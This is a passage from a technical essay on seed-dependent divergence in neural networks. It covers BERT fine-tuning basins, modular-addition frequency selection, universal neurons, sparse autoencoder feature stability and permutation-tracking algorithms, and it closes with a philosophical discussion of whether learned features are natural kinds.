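A barrier shows that two models differ, but not in which layers. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used stitching to find which layers differ. They ran the early layers of one BERT model, passed the activations unchanged to the later layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. If the two models represent sentences the same way at the join, accuracy should hardly fall.

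They used the ten best and the ten worst of the 100 models on the misleading HANS pairs. Joining any two models early cost almost nothing. When the first model supplied more than 75% of the layers, accuracy fell sharply if the pair mixed a good model with a bad one, but still hardly fell if both came from the same group. BERT-Base has 12 layers, so the difference lies mainly in the last three or so. A statistical comparison of the activations separated the groups in the same late layers. (The text of the paper reports higher similarity scores between the groups than within them, which contradicts its own definition and is probably a slip.)

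The runs may have different circuits for subjects and objects, or they may give different weight to a circuit they all inherited. The late split fits the second possibility better, but it is not decisive, because fine-tuning may barely change the early layers of any model, and accuracy on MNLI doesn't reflect differences that matter only for sentences like those in HANS. Brown and colleagues also compared only the extremes, so they did not establish whether the models in between differ in the same place.

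### Order, initial classifier and training recipe

In the 100 BERT runs, the order of the examples and the classifier's starting weights varied together. Two further experiments by Juneja and colleagues help to separate their effects. In one, they fine-tuned BERT 48 times to judge whether sentences are grammatical, varying only the order of the examples. One of the 48 models fell outside the main basin, and it did best on sentences from linguistics papers that the training data didn't cover. The order alone can therefore lead a run outside the main basin, though it rarely did in this task.

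In the other experiment, they trained the classifier on its own before fine-tuning the rest of BERT on MNLI, and the clusters largely disappeared. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, so runs can't get stuck in separate valleys, and every run begins full fine-tuning with nearly the same classifier. This suggests that the classifier's random starting weights caused much of the split, although the procedure also changes how far the rest of the network's weights move.

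The pretrained model matters too. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters on MNLI and did much better on the misleading pairs. Training software can also affect which solution a run reaches. In *Generalization in NLI* (2021), BERT-Base averaged 54% on HANS over three runs with one training program and 69% over 16 runs with another. Its MNLI accuracy was 83.7% and 84.0%, respectively. The 15-point gap on HANS is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.8 and 4 points.

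### Moving a network to a different solution

If basins correspond to strategies, pushing a network out of its basin should be able to change its strategy. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' accuracy intact. A classifier that recognises planes by the sky behind them is not mechanistically similar to one that uses shape, because only the first will fail when the background changes. This definition concerns behaviour, so two mechanistically similar networks could still use different circuits.

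Lubana and colleagues added a small coloured box to photographs from ten classes, and its position indicated the class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, and one trained without boxes ignored it. Curved paths of low loss connected the two networks, but straight lines did not, even after the researchers matched the units. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss line connects two networks, after allowing for reordered units, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. They report proving this for a simple network with one hidden layer. However, dissimilar networks can sometimes have a straight low-loss line between them.

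Ordinary fine-tuning on images without boxes often failed to stop the network from relying on the box. With small or medium learning rates, the network usually remained linearly connected to its starting point and still used the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two, and the network learned to ignore the box. Lubana and colleagues then designed a training objective to create this barrier. It rewards high loss at a random point on the line back to the original network, and similar internal representations for images with and without boxes. The table shows the results for networks whose original training images had boxes 60% of the time, after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images.

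| Method | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with the box in a random position | Accuracy with the right box on a wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning with an added barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

In the last column, a high score means that the network classifies by the box, and a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. The new method almost completely removed the network's reliance on the box here. It worked less well with 100 classes and boxes on 90% of the original images, where the equivalent score was still 46.0%. The barrier alone would only push the network away from its old solution, so the method needs the second reward to guide it to a solution that ignores the box. To use the method, researchers have to know in advance which shortcut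 they want to remove.

This test would be harder to interpret for modular addition. Reordering units cannot make the weights of two networks that use different frequencies match, so a straight line between them would probably cross a barrier even if both networks run the same algorithm.

### Which solutions give the largest margin

Barriers describe where runs ended, but they do not explain why training reached those solutions. One theoretical answer is that training with a small penalty on large weights favours the solution with the largest margin between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* proves what this solution looks like for addition modulo a prime *n*, in a network with one hidden layer of units that square their input.

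Each unit has one set of weights for *a*, one for *b* and one for the answer *c*. In a maximum-margin network, all three are waves of a single frequency, and the phases for *a* and *b* add up to the phase for *c*. A single frequency is best because a unit's contribution to the average margin is a sum, over frequencies, of the product of its three wave strengths, while the penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a unit splits its strength equally between two frequencies, each strength is divided by √2, so each product is about 0.35 of what a single frequency would give, and the two together come to only 0.71.

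The second part of the theorem is that the network as a whole must use every frequency. In the best solution, all wrong answers get the same score, so no single one limits the margin. A sum of waves cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) can score them equally only if it includes all the frequencies. For *n* = 59, adding the 29 waves with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 29 and every wrong answer −0.5.

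The theory therefore predicts that all seeds learn the same set of frequencies and differ mainly in the phases and the number of units for each frequency. The condition on each unit fixes the sum of its two input phases but not their difference, and this difference distinguishes a disc from a torus. Trained networks of the kind in the theorem came close to these predictions. But the theorem requires at least 4(*n* − 1) hidden units, squared activations, an unusual penalty on the sum of the cubes of the units' weight norms, and training on all pairs. It also describes the best possible solution, which training need not reach. Ordinary transformers, which often learn only three to five frequencies, fall outside the theorem. Ordinary ReLU networks with a standard penalty came close to using one frequency per unit, but about a tenth of a typical unit's power remained in other frequencies.

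For some groups the main theorem doesn't cover, the same analysis predicts that only some of the irreducible representations appear. A missing representation is then due to the task rather than the random seed. Without such an analysis, a handful of seeds would not be enough to tell these two causes apart.

### Competition between frequencies

The starting weights seem to determine which frequency each unit learns. In a study by He and colleagues, networks with 512 ReLU units were trained to add modulo 23, where there are 11 frequencies. Each unit's weights start as a random mixture of all 11 frequencies, and by the end of training only one remains.

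For each frequency, a unit has a strength α in its input weights, a strength β in its output weights, and a misalignment *D*. The misalignment is the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase, which a finished unit reduces to zero. While all the weights are small, neither the units nor the frequencies within a unit affect one another. For units that square their input, He and colleagues derived these approximate equations:

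dα/d*t* ≈ 2*n* · αβ · cos *D*

dβ/d*t* ≈ *n* · α² · cos *D*

d*D*/d*t* ≈ −*n* · (4β − α²/β) · sin *D*

A well-aligned frequency grows faster because cos *D* is larger, and a strong one grows faster because α and β appear on the right-hand side, so small initial differences become large. If two frequencies in a unit are perfectly aligned, with α equal to √2 · β, and one starts 10% stronger, the weaker one grows only tenfold in the time the stronger one grows a hundredfold. If all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability. The starting weights largely determine the outcome, and He and colleagues call this a lottery in which those weights are the tickets.

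The eventual solution also emerges early. When He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay, the single-frequency pattern had begun to form by step 2,200, when the network had memorised its training pairs but still failed on unseen ones. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each unit, and test accuracy rose. Similarly, late in fine-tuning, Juneja and colleagues' Quora models that were deep inside one cluster moved further towards its centre, and only those near the boundary crossed it.

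*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the same sequence in a different task, where a network learns to imitate a small "teacher" network. In one run with 1,000 hidden units, each unit first turned towards one of two opposite directions, and the sign of its initial output weight determined which one. All the units were within 0.05 radians of their directions by step 3,540, well before the network fitted the data. According to the paper's theory, the starting weights also determine how much each unit contributes to the final solution.

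The lottery makes wide networks more alike, even though individual units can't be predicted without their starting weights. With 512 units and 11 frequencies, chance alone would give each frequency about 47 units on average, and He and colleagues found every frequency in their wide networks. In such networks, the seed changes which units learn which frequencies but hardly changes the overall solution.

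The lottery alone can't explain why some trained networks use so few frequencies. If 512 units each picked one of the 29 frequencies modulo 59 at random, the chance that a particular frequency got no units would be about 2 in 100 million. Yet the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published has 512 hidden units and only six circles. Either something removes whole frequencies later in training, or the units influence one another's choice. Having few frequencies is not an advantage in itself, at least in the simple networks that He and colleagues built by hand. With 128 units of fixed strength, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

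Neither theory covers attention, so neither can explain why raising the attention rate moves networks from the pizza towards the clock, or predict which solution a transformer near the boundary between the two will reach.

### How many runs it takes to find the solutions

For most networks, theory does not give a complete list of solutions, so researchers have to sample them by training from many seeds. If a share *q* of runs reaches a solution, the chance that *m* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*m*, a rule that also covers the risk of missing a representation in S5. For a solution that 5% of runs reach, this chance is 0.95⁴ = 0.81 with four seeds and 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08 with 50. A 95% chance of seeing such a solution at least once requires 59 seeds, or 299 if only 1% of runs reach it.

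The table applies the formula to the main studies. The last column gives the largest share of training runs a solution could account for and still have at least a 5% chance of not appearing in the study.

| Study | Runs per setting | Chance of missing a 5% solution | Largest share that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues, most groups | 4 | 0.81 | 53% |
| D'Amour and colleagues, pretraining seeds | 5 | 0.77 | 45% |
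| Juneja and colleagues, grammar task | 48 | 0.09 | 6% |
| Chughtai and colleagues, S5 | 50 | 0.08 | 6% |
| McCoy, Min and Linzen, MNLI | 100 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, each architecture | 703 | almost 0 | 0.4% |

A small study could easily miss the smaller BERT basin. If 12% of fine-tuning runs reach it, a set of five runs would miss it 53% of the time, and a researcher would probably conclude that BERT learns MNLI in one way. The frequency of the lone outlier on the grammar task is even more uncertain. One case in 48 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%, and if the true share is 1 in 48, a repeat of the experiment would find no outlier 36% of the time.

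These figures limit how common an unseen solution can be, but not how many there are. The last 3% of runs could contain one rare solution or 50. The arithmetic also assumes that the researchers would recognise a new solution. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had a large sample of 703 networks per architecture, but they summarised them mainly by their phases and two metrics, so a few networks with a different algorithm and ordinary scores would have gone unnoticed.

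A rough test of whether a list of solutions is complete is to divide the number that appeared only once by the number of runs, which estimates the chance that the next run will produce a new one. For the grammar task this is 1/48, or 2%, if each basin counts as one solution. For the four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, it is 100%, because each learned a different set of three or four frequencies. Finding every set would take a very large number of runs, since there are 395,010 ways to choose three or four of the 56 frequencies. Even if we treat two sets as the same when relabelling the numbers turns one into the other, 7,061 remain.

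S5, by contrast, has six non-trivial representations, and only 62 combinations of them can solve the task, so 50 seeds can find most of the common ones. Whether training on modular addition has only a few attractors therefore depends on what counts as one solution. If each set of frequencies counts separately, no existing study comes close to listing them all. If all networks that add up waves of a few frequencies count as one solution, four seeds were enough to find it, though too few to rule out a rarer alternative.

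## How much language models trained from different seeds share

Researchers test whether the divergence seen in small networks also appears in language models by training the same model from several random seeds and comparing the copies part by part.

Training a language model from many seeds is expensive, so most comparisons rely on a few collections of models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less stability. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run saw the data in the same order. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, was fairly stable, so models that predict text about equally well can differ in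 particular skills.

### Neurons that recur

The best-known comparison of internals is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different seeds. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

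Two models that hold the same information will show some correlation even if no single neurons correspond. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues also mixed the neurons of each layer at random, roughly a rotation of the layer's activation space, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. They scored each neuron by the difference:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

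They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, a cut-off they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest the share may fall as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium.

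A search for matching neurons misses features that are spread over many neurons, so the copies may have learned the same features even though only a small share of their neurons match. The result is evidence against using the neuron as the unit of comparison, and Gurnee and colleagues read it the same way.

The universal neurons usually have clear meanings. The most common kind fires on one particular word or part of a word. Others fire when the previous token contains a comma, at certain positions in the text, or on medical writing. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that fires on the letter itself and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. In the later layers, most universal neurons raise or lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050.

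Few neurons correspond one to one across the five copies of GPT-2 medium, but the copies have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths. In all five, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until neurons that lower them take over near the end.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Deleting them significantly raised the loss, so the models do use them.

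### Attention heads and circuits

An attention head is a unit of attention that reads from earlier positions in the text according to its own pattern. Circuits in language models consist largely of such heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of GPT-like models, with 50 seeds for each design of two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each twelve-layer design. They compared heads by their attention patterns on 100 prompts:

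stability of a head = average over the other runs of its similarity to the best-matching head in the same layer.

Heads in the middle layers matched worst. In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Part of the dip may come from how the score works. A head with several near-copies in its own network is easier to match in another, because any of the copies can serve as the match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle are more distinctive.

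Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made attention heads clearly more stable across seeds in the deeper models and hardly changed perplexity. How similar the attention heads are in models trained from different seeds therefore depends partly on a training choice that has almost no effect on accuracy.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was consistently more stable across seeds than the heads that feed into it. Different sets of heads can apparently add up to similar totals, much as six units and five units can span the same space of faces.

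There is also evidence that models trained from different seeds agree at a coarser scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by how a small model's attention heads respond to them, and repeats this for four seeds. The overall shape of the map recurred, including a separate "fin" of spacing tokens. The comparison is largely visual, so it doesn't measure how much the details differ.

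Heads diverge partly because a network can often put the same mechanism in several places. An induction circuit, for example, uses two heads to continue a repeated sequence. One records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses this to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a transformer with three layers and one head per layer has three pairs of heads that could form this circuit, and training settles on one pair or a mixture. The starting weights influence which pair forms the circuit, but the outcome is hard to predict from them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Two copies that used different pairs would have the same algorithm in different places.

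*What, Where, and How* draws the same distinction by comparing two code models. The models had circuits for largely the same concepts, but the layers that processed each concept differed, as did the way the circuits built up over the layers. The models differ in more than their seeds, so this shows only that two models can share concepts without sharing where or how they process them.

### Autoencoders that disagree about one model

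Sparse autoencoders can find features spread over many neurons because they look for directions in the activations. But autoencoders are also trained from a random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same copy of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights.

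Each autoencoder learned about 32,000 features. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. Paulo and Belrose paired features one to one across autoencoders, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this test, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B.

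When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched features had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The overlap shrank as they increased the number of features. It was larger for an older type of autoencoder, for which earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap.

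The autoencoders were all trained on one Pythia model, so the differences in the features they found come from the autoencoders, not from differences between networks. The same variation affects comparisons between networks. If autoencoders for two language models share 40% of their features, two autoencoders for a single model might share no more than that. A comparison between seeds of a language model therefore needs a baseline from several autoencoders trained on one seed.

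Researchers can directly compare decoder vectors from one model, but for two separately trained models they have to either align the activation spaces first or compare when the features activate.

To study the unmatched features more closely, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. That is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because these autoencoders were half the size. Most features reappeared in nearly all the autoencoders, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

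Removing the stable features, those that recurred, damaged the reconstruction of the activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns. Substrings appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

As a group, the unstable features occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, but this part was much the same for every seed, so the features were not noise. The autoencoders divided this shared subspace into different directions. For example, in three-dimensional space, one autoencoder might use the three coordinate axes, and another the perpendicular directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the whole space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other,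 so no features would match at a threshold of 0.7.

Automated searches for circuits show a similar pattern. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) runs such a search on five Pythia models under five input conditions, with three independent draws for each. Of the connections found in only one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of the three draws. Of those found in all five conditions, which form a shared core, 57% to 82% appeared in every draw. The core alone gave the correct token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit gave it. The core recurs across draws partly because of how it is defined, since only connections that the search finds easily can turn up in all five conditions. But that does not explain why the core predicts nearly as well as the full circuit.

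The result of a control experiment can depend on which random heads are deleted. To test whether particular heads matter for continuing repeated sequences, researchers delete them and compare the effect with deleting the same number of random heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a Pythia model with one billion parameters scored 4.05% when intact. Deleting one random set of heads raised the score to 36.05%, but the scores after deleting eight other random sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%.

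### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

The clearest case of two algorithms in language models comes from a task close to multiplying permutations in S5. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the current order of the objects.

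Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model used the obvious method of applying the permutations one at a time. Some models seemed to use what they call the associative algorithm, which relies on the fact that permutations can be grouped in any way that keeps their order, so that *abcd* equals (*ab*)(*cd*). After the first layer, each position holds the product of the last two permutations, and this number doubles with each further layer. Seven layers cover 128 permutations, enough for the whole sequence.

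Other models seemed to use a parity-associative algorithm. These models first compute whether the final permutation is even or odd by counting the odd permutations in the sequence, which takes a few layers whatever the sequence's length. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible answers, for example 60 of the 120 orders of five objects. The models then find which of the remaining answers is correct by combining groups of permutations, as in the associative algorithm.

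To tell the two apart, Li, Guo and Andreas predicted how each would behave in several tests. In one, called an interchange intervention, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, restored the original activations in one layer at all positions up to a certain point, and checked whether the original answer returned. In another, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to read the parity from the activations.

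| Test | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Putting back original activations | The stretch needed to restore the answer doubles with each layer | In the middle layers, part of the answer returns, but not its parity |
| Reading parity with a probe | Possible in the last layer at most | Possible in early to middle layers |
| Sequences longer than in training | Parity and full answer fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer than the full answer |
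| Attention in early layers | No heads that pick out odd permutations | Some heads attend to odd permutations |
| Course of training | Parity and full answer improve together | Parity first, full answer later |

The probe and the restored activations always put a model in the same group, so the split is less likely to be an artifact of either test. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complicated. The parity-associative models also seem to represent information other than parity differently from run to run, so this group may contain several solutions.

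In some cases, two runs that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms. Across the study, architecture and starting weights had the most effect on which algorithm a model learned, and model size had little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one.

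Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned by changing what they trained it on first. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have favoured the associative one. Models first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, with permutations as words and a simple topic structure, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of random permutations did not change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm.

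These two solutions are easier to defend as different algorithms than clock and pizza, because they compute different intermediate quantities and behave differently on long sequences. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The two algorithms still overlap somewhat, since both combine ever longer groups of permutations. The task is also artificial, and the study leaves open whether language models use either algorithm to follow a situation described in ordinary text.

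### Differences left by pretraining

D'Amour and colleagues found that BERT models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run resemble one another more than those from different runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They pretrained 278 small transformers, each from a different seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, without its coordinates.

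They then fine-tuned every model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities came from the Americas or all four from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and the median model got 89% of unseen examples of the same kind as the training data right. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed had much less effect, except in models near the boundary between success and failure.

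To test whether the internal representation was responsible, Yang and Park trained two unsuccessful models to imitate a successful model's fifth-layer activations on ordinary pretraining text, and kept this objective during fine-tuning. The two models then reached 28% and 27% on the mixed examples. When trained to imitate the successful model's outputs instead, they stayed at about 7%, although their predictions had become more similar to that model's. So models can give similar outputs on the pretraining text and still differ internally in a way that affects what they can learn next.

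The imitating models remained well below the successful one, which had scored at least 40%, so one layer does not contain everything behind its success. The method also worked in Pythia models pretrained from different seeds, on questions that require combining two facts. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on the out-of-distribution test rose to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for a control model that imitated itself. Only activations from the deep layers helped.

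### Whether representations converge as models grow

All of these comparisons used models that are small by current standards, and larger models may have more in common. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are coming to represent data in more similar ways, even when one models images and another models text. As both kinds of model get larger, the distances between inputs in their representations become more alike. Huh and colleagues propose that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

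*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a model's width and depth can each inflate measured similarity. When representations have many dimensions and are compared on few inputs, even unrelated ones look somewhat alike on measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could score high by chance. Two models with 12 layers have 144 pairs, while two with 32 layers have 1,024.

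Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right images, and to calculate the best score again, many times over. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = max((observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), 0).

With a threshold of 0.5, an observed similarity of 0.6 is rescaled to 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied this rescaling to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

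| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarity of all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best alignment | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten inputs are closest to each input | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and say this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. They write that the trend in the global measures "largely disappears", which is a little strong because a correlation of 0.45 is still some trend. Bali and colleagues also used CKA to show that the residual stream is stable, but they used only 100 prompts, so width may have raised their scores too.

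*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues' local and global measures differ in more than scale. The local measure depends only on which inputs are related, while the global measures also depend on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore adds a global measure that depends only on which inputs are related. This measure counts the links that two models share in their minimum spanning trees, where a model's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After the same correction, this overlap also generally rose with capability. The trend weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to agree.

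The new measure is meant to be global, but it partly repeats the local one. A minimum spanning tree links every point to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. The distance test is also strict. Its moderate setting gives almost no credit to two distances that differ by 10%, so models that roughly agree on distances would still fail.

None of these studies varies only the seed. But if models of text and models of images agree on which inputs are related, two language models that differ only in seed probably agree at least as well. Their individual parts may not match, though. The dip in the stability of attention heads grew with depth, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* the share of core connections that appeared in every draw fell from 82% in the smallest Pythia model to 57% in the largest.

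Shared neighbours also don't establish that two models compute in the same way. A clock network and a pizza network with the same frequencies place the numbers on the same circles, so each number has the same neighbours in both. Conversely, two pizza networks with different frequencies use the same algorithm, but each number has different neighbours in each.

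## Does divergence refute the natural-kind reading?

Whether two pizza networks with different frequencies have the same features depends on what makes two things members of one kind. Philosophers have mostly discussed membership in a kind using chemical elements and animal species, and their accounts lead to different answers for neural networks.

### Essences and clusters

Essentialists hold that each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all and only its members have. The essence of gold is an atomic nucleus with 79 protons. Such kinds have sharp boundaries. For example, no atom lies between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains that this account fits biology badly. There is no sequence of genes that all fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster* have and no other animal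 has, and species change gradually into other species.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an alternative for such cases, the homeostatic property cluster. On this view, a kind is a family of properties that some mechanism keeps together, and a member can lack any one of them. For example, many animals have a colour that hides them from predators. A mutation may produce an animal of a different colour, but predators are likely to catch it before it breeds, so the species stays fairly uniform. The boundaries of such kinds can be vague. Another philosopher, Slater, leaves out the mechanism and requires only that the cluster is stable enough to support inferences.

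Small networks contain candidate natural kinds that fit each account. The irreducible representations of S5 have essences, because mathematical definitions fix them exactly and nothing lies halfway between the standard representation and standard-sign. The hidden units of modular-addition networks fit Boyd's account better. A typical unit has a single frequency in all its weights, and its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Training keeps these properties together, because a well-aligned frequency outgrows the others in its unit and weight decay removes the weaker ones. Some units keep a faint second frequency. An essentialist would have to exclude these units or change the definition, but Boyd's account can treat them as imperfect members of the kind.

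Boyd's account also has a weakness, raised by the philosopher Craver, who objects that human conventions partly determine when two mechanisms are of the same kind. The clock and pizza algorithms are an example, since researchers agree on most of the measurements but disagree about whether there is one mechanism or two.

A further objection, that networks cannot belong to a natural kind because people build them, is weak. People choose only the architecture, the data and the training method, and have to discover which frequencies a network learns as they would with any natural object. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes interpretability as a natural science with unusual objects, which are both artificial and formal, since a network is a mathematical function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still open to debate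 whether purely synthetic compounds, such as the bismuth germanate in particle detectors, can belong to natural kinds.

### The test of projectibility

Both accounts are meant to explain why we can learn about a whole kind from a few of its members. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, calls this projectibility. A generalisation of the form "All Fs are G" is projectible if finding Fs that are G gives us more reason to expect that the next F will be G. "All emeralds are green" is projectible, but "All the coins in my pockets are copper" is not, because even if it is true, we would have to check every coin to establish it.

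Here, F is a group of networks and G is a finding about one of them. The table applies the test to findings by Chughtai and colleagues, Stander and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and McCoy, Min and Linzen. The networks in each row have the same design.

| Finding in one network | How far it holds in the others |
|---|---|
| S5: the units respond to cosets | Nearly all units in 128 networks |
| S5: the network has a complete ρ-set circuit | 55 of 100 networks |
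| S5: the transformer uses standard-sign | Two of four transformers |
| Addition modulo 113: the transformer uses a particular set of frequencies | None of the other three |
| BERT: the model answers "entailment" to nearly every passive | All 100 runs |
| BERT: the model gets 66% of subject-object swaps right | The runs scored from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% |

Some findings about a network can therefore project well while others about the same network do not project at all. Whether a finding projects also depends on which group of networks we consider. The failure on passives projects from one fine-tuning run to another, but all 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so it may not project to a model with different pretraining.

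Even a projectible finding gains only modest support from one network. Suppose a researcher starts by treating every share of networks that could have some property, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The chance that the first network has the property is then 1/2. Finding it there raises the chance for the next network to 2/3. If all of the first 50 networks have it, the chance for the next is 51/52, or about 98%.

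### The refutation argument

The argument against the natural-kind reading has five steps:

1. If learned features are natural kinds, a finding about a feature in one network holds in other networks trained on the same task.
2. The finding can hold in another network only if that network has the feature.
3. Networks trained on the same task to the same accuracy often have different features.
4. So a finding about a feature in one network often fails to hold in others.
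5. So learned features are not natural kinds.

Most of the evidence from divergent networks bears on step 3. The evidence is strongest for S5, where networks that differ only in their seed learn different representations. It is weaker for the clock and the pizza, because ordinary and constant attention may both lead to networks that mostly add waves. The BERT runs support step 3 only indirectly, because their scores show different behaviour but don't identify the features behind it.

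The argument fails at step 1. Gold is a natural kind although most rocks contain none, and measuring the melting point of one sample does not show how common gold is. Similarly, a feature can be a natural kind if findings about it hold in the networks *that have it*, however few they are. Strong universality is a claim about how widespread features are, so it can be false while the natural-kind reading is true.

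Step 3 is also compatible with the idea that features reflect the structure of the world. The standard representation and standard-sign both belong to S5 itself, so neither network invented the one it learned. The group has more structure than either network needs to solve the task, so the two can use different parts of it.

Repairing the argument would require showing that networks with the same feature still differ in ways that matter. The evidence for this is mixed. Two S5 transformers that had learned the sign and standard representations were almost identical, but two S5 networks without attention that had learned the same pair differed widely in how well the algorithm explained their logits. The S5 networks that depart from the ρ-set circuit also show that networks can share a type of unit without sharing a circuit. So a researcher can infer some things about a new network from a feature's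 name, but still has to check how the network combines its features.

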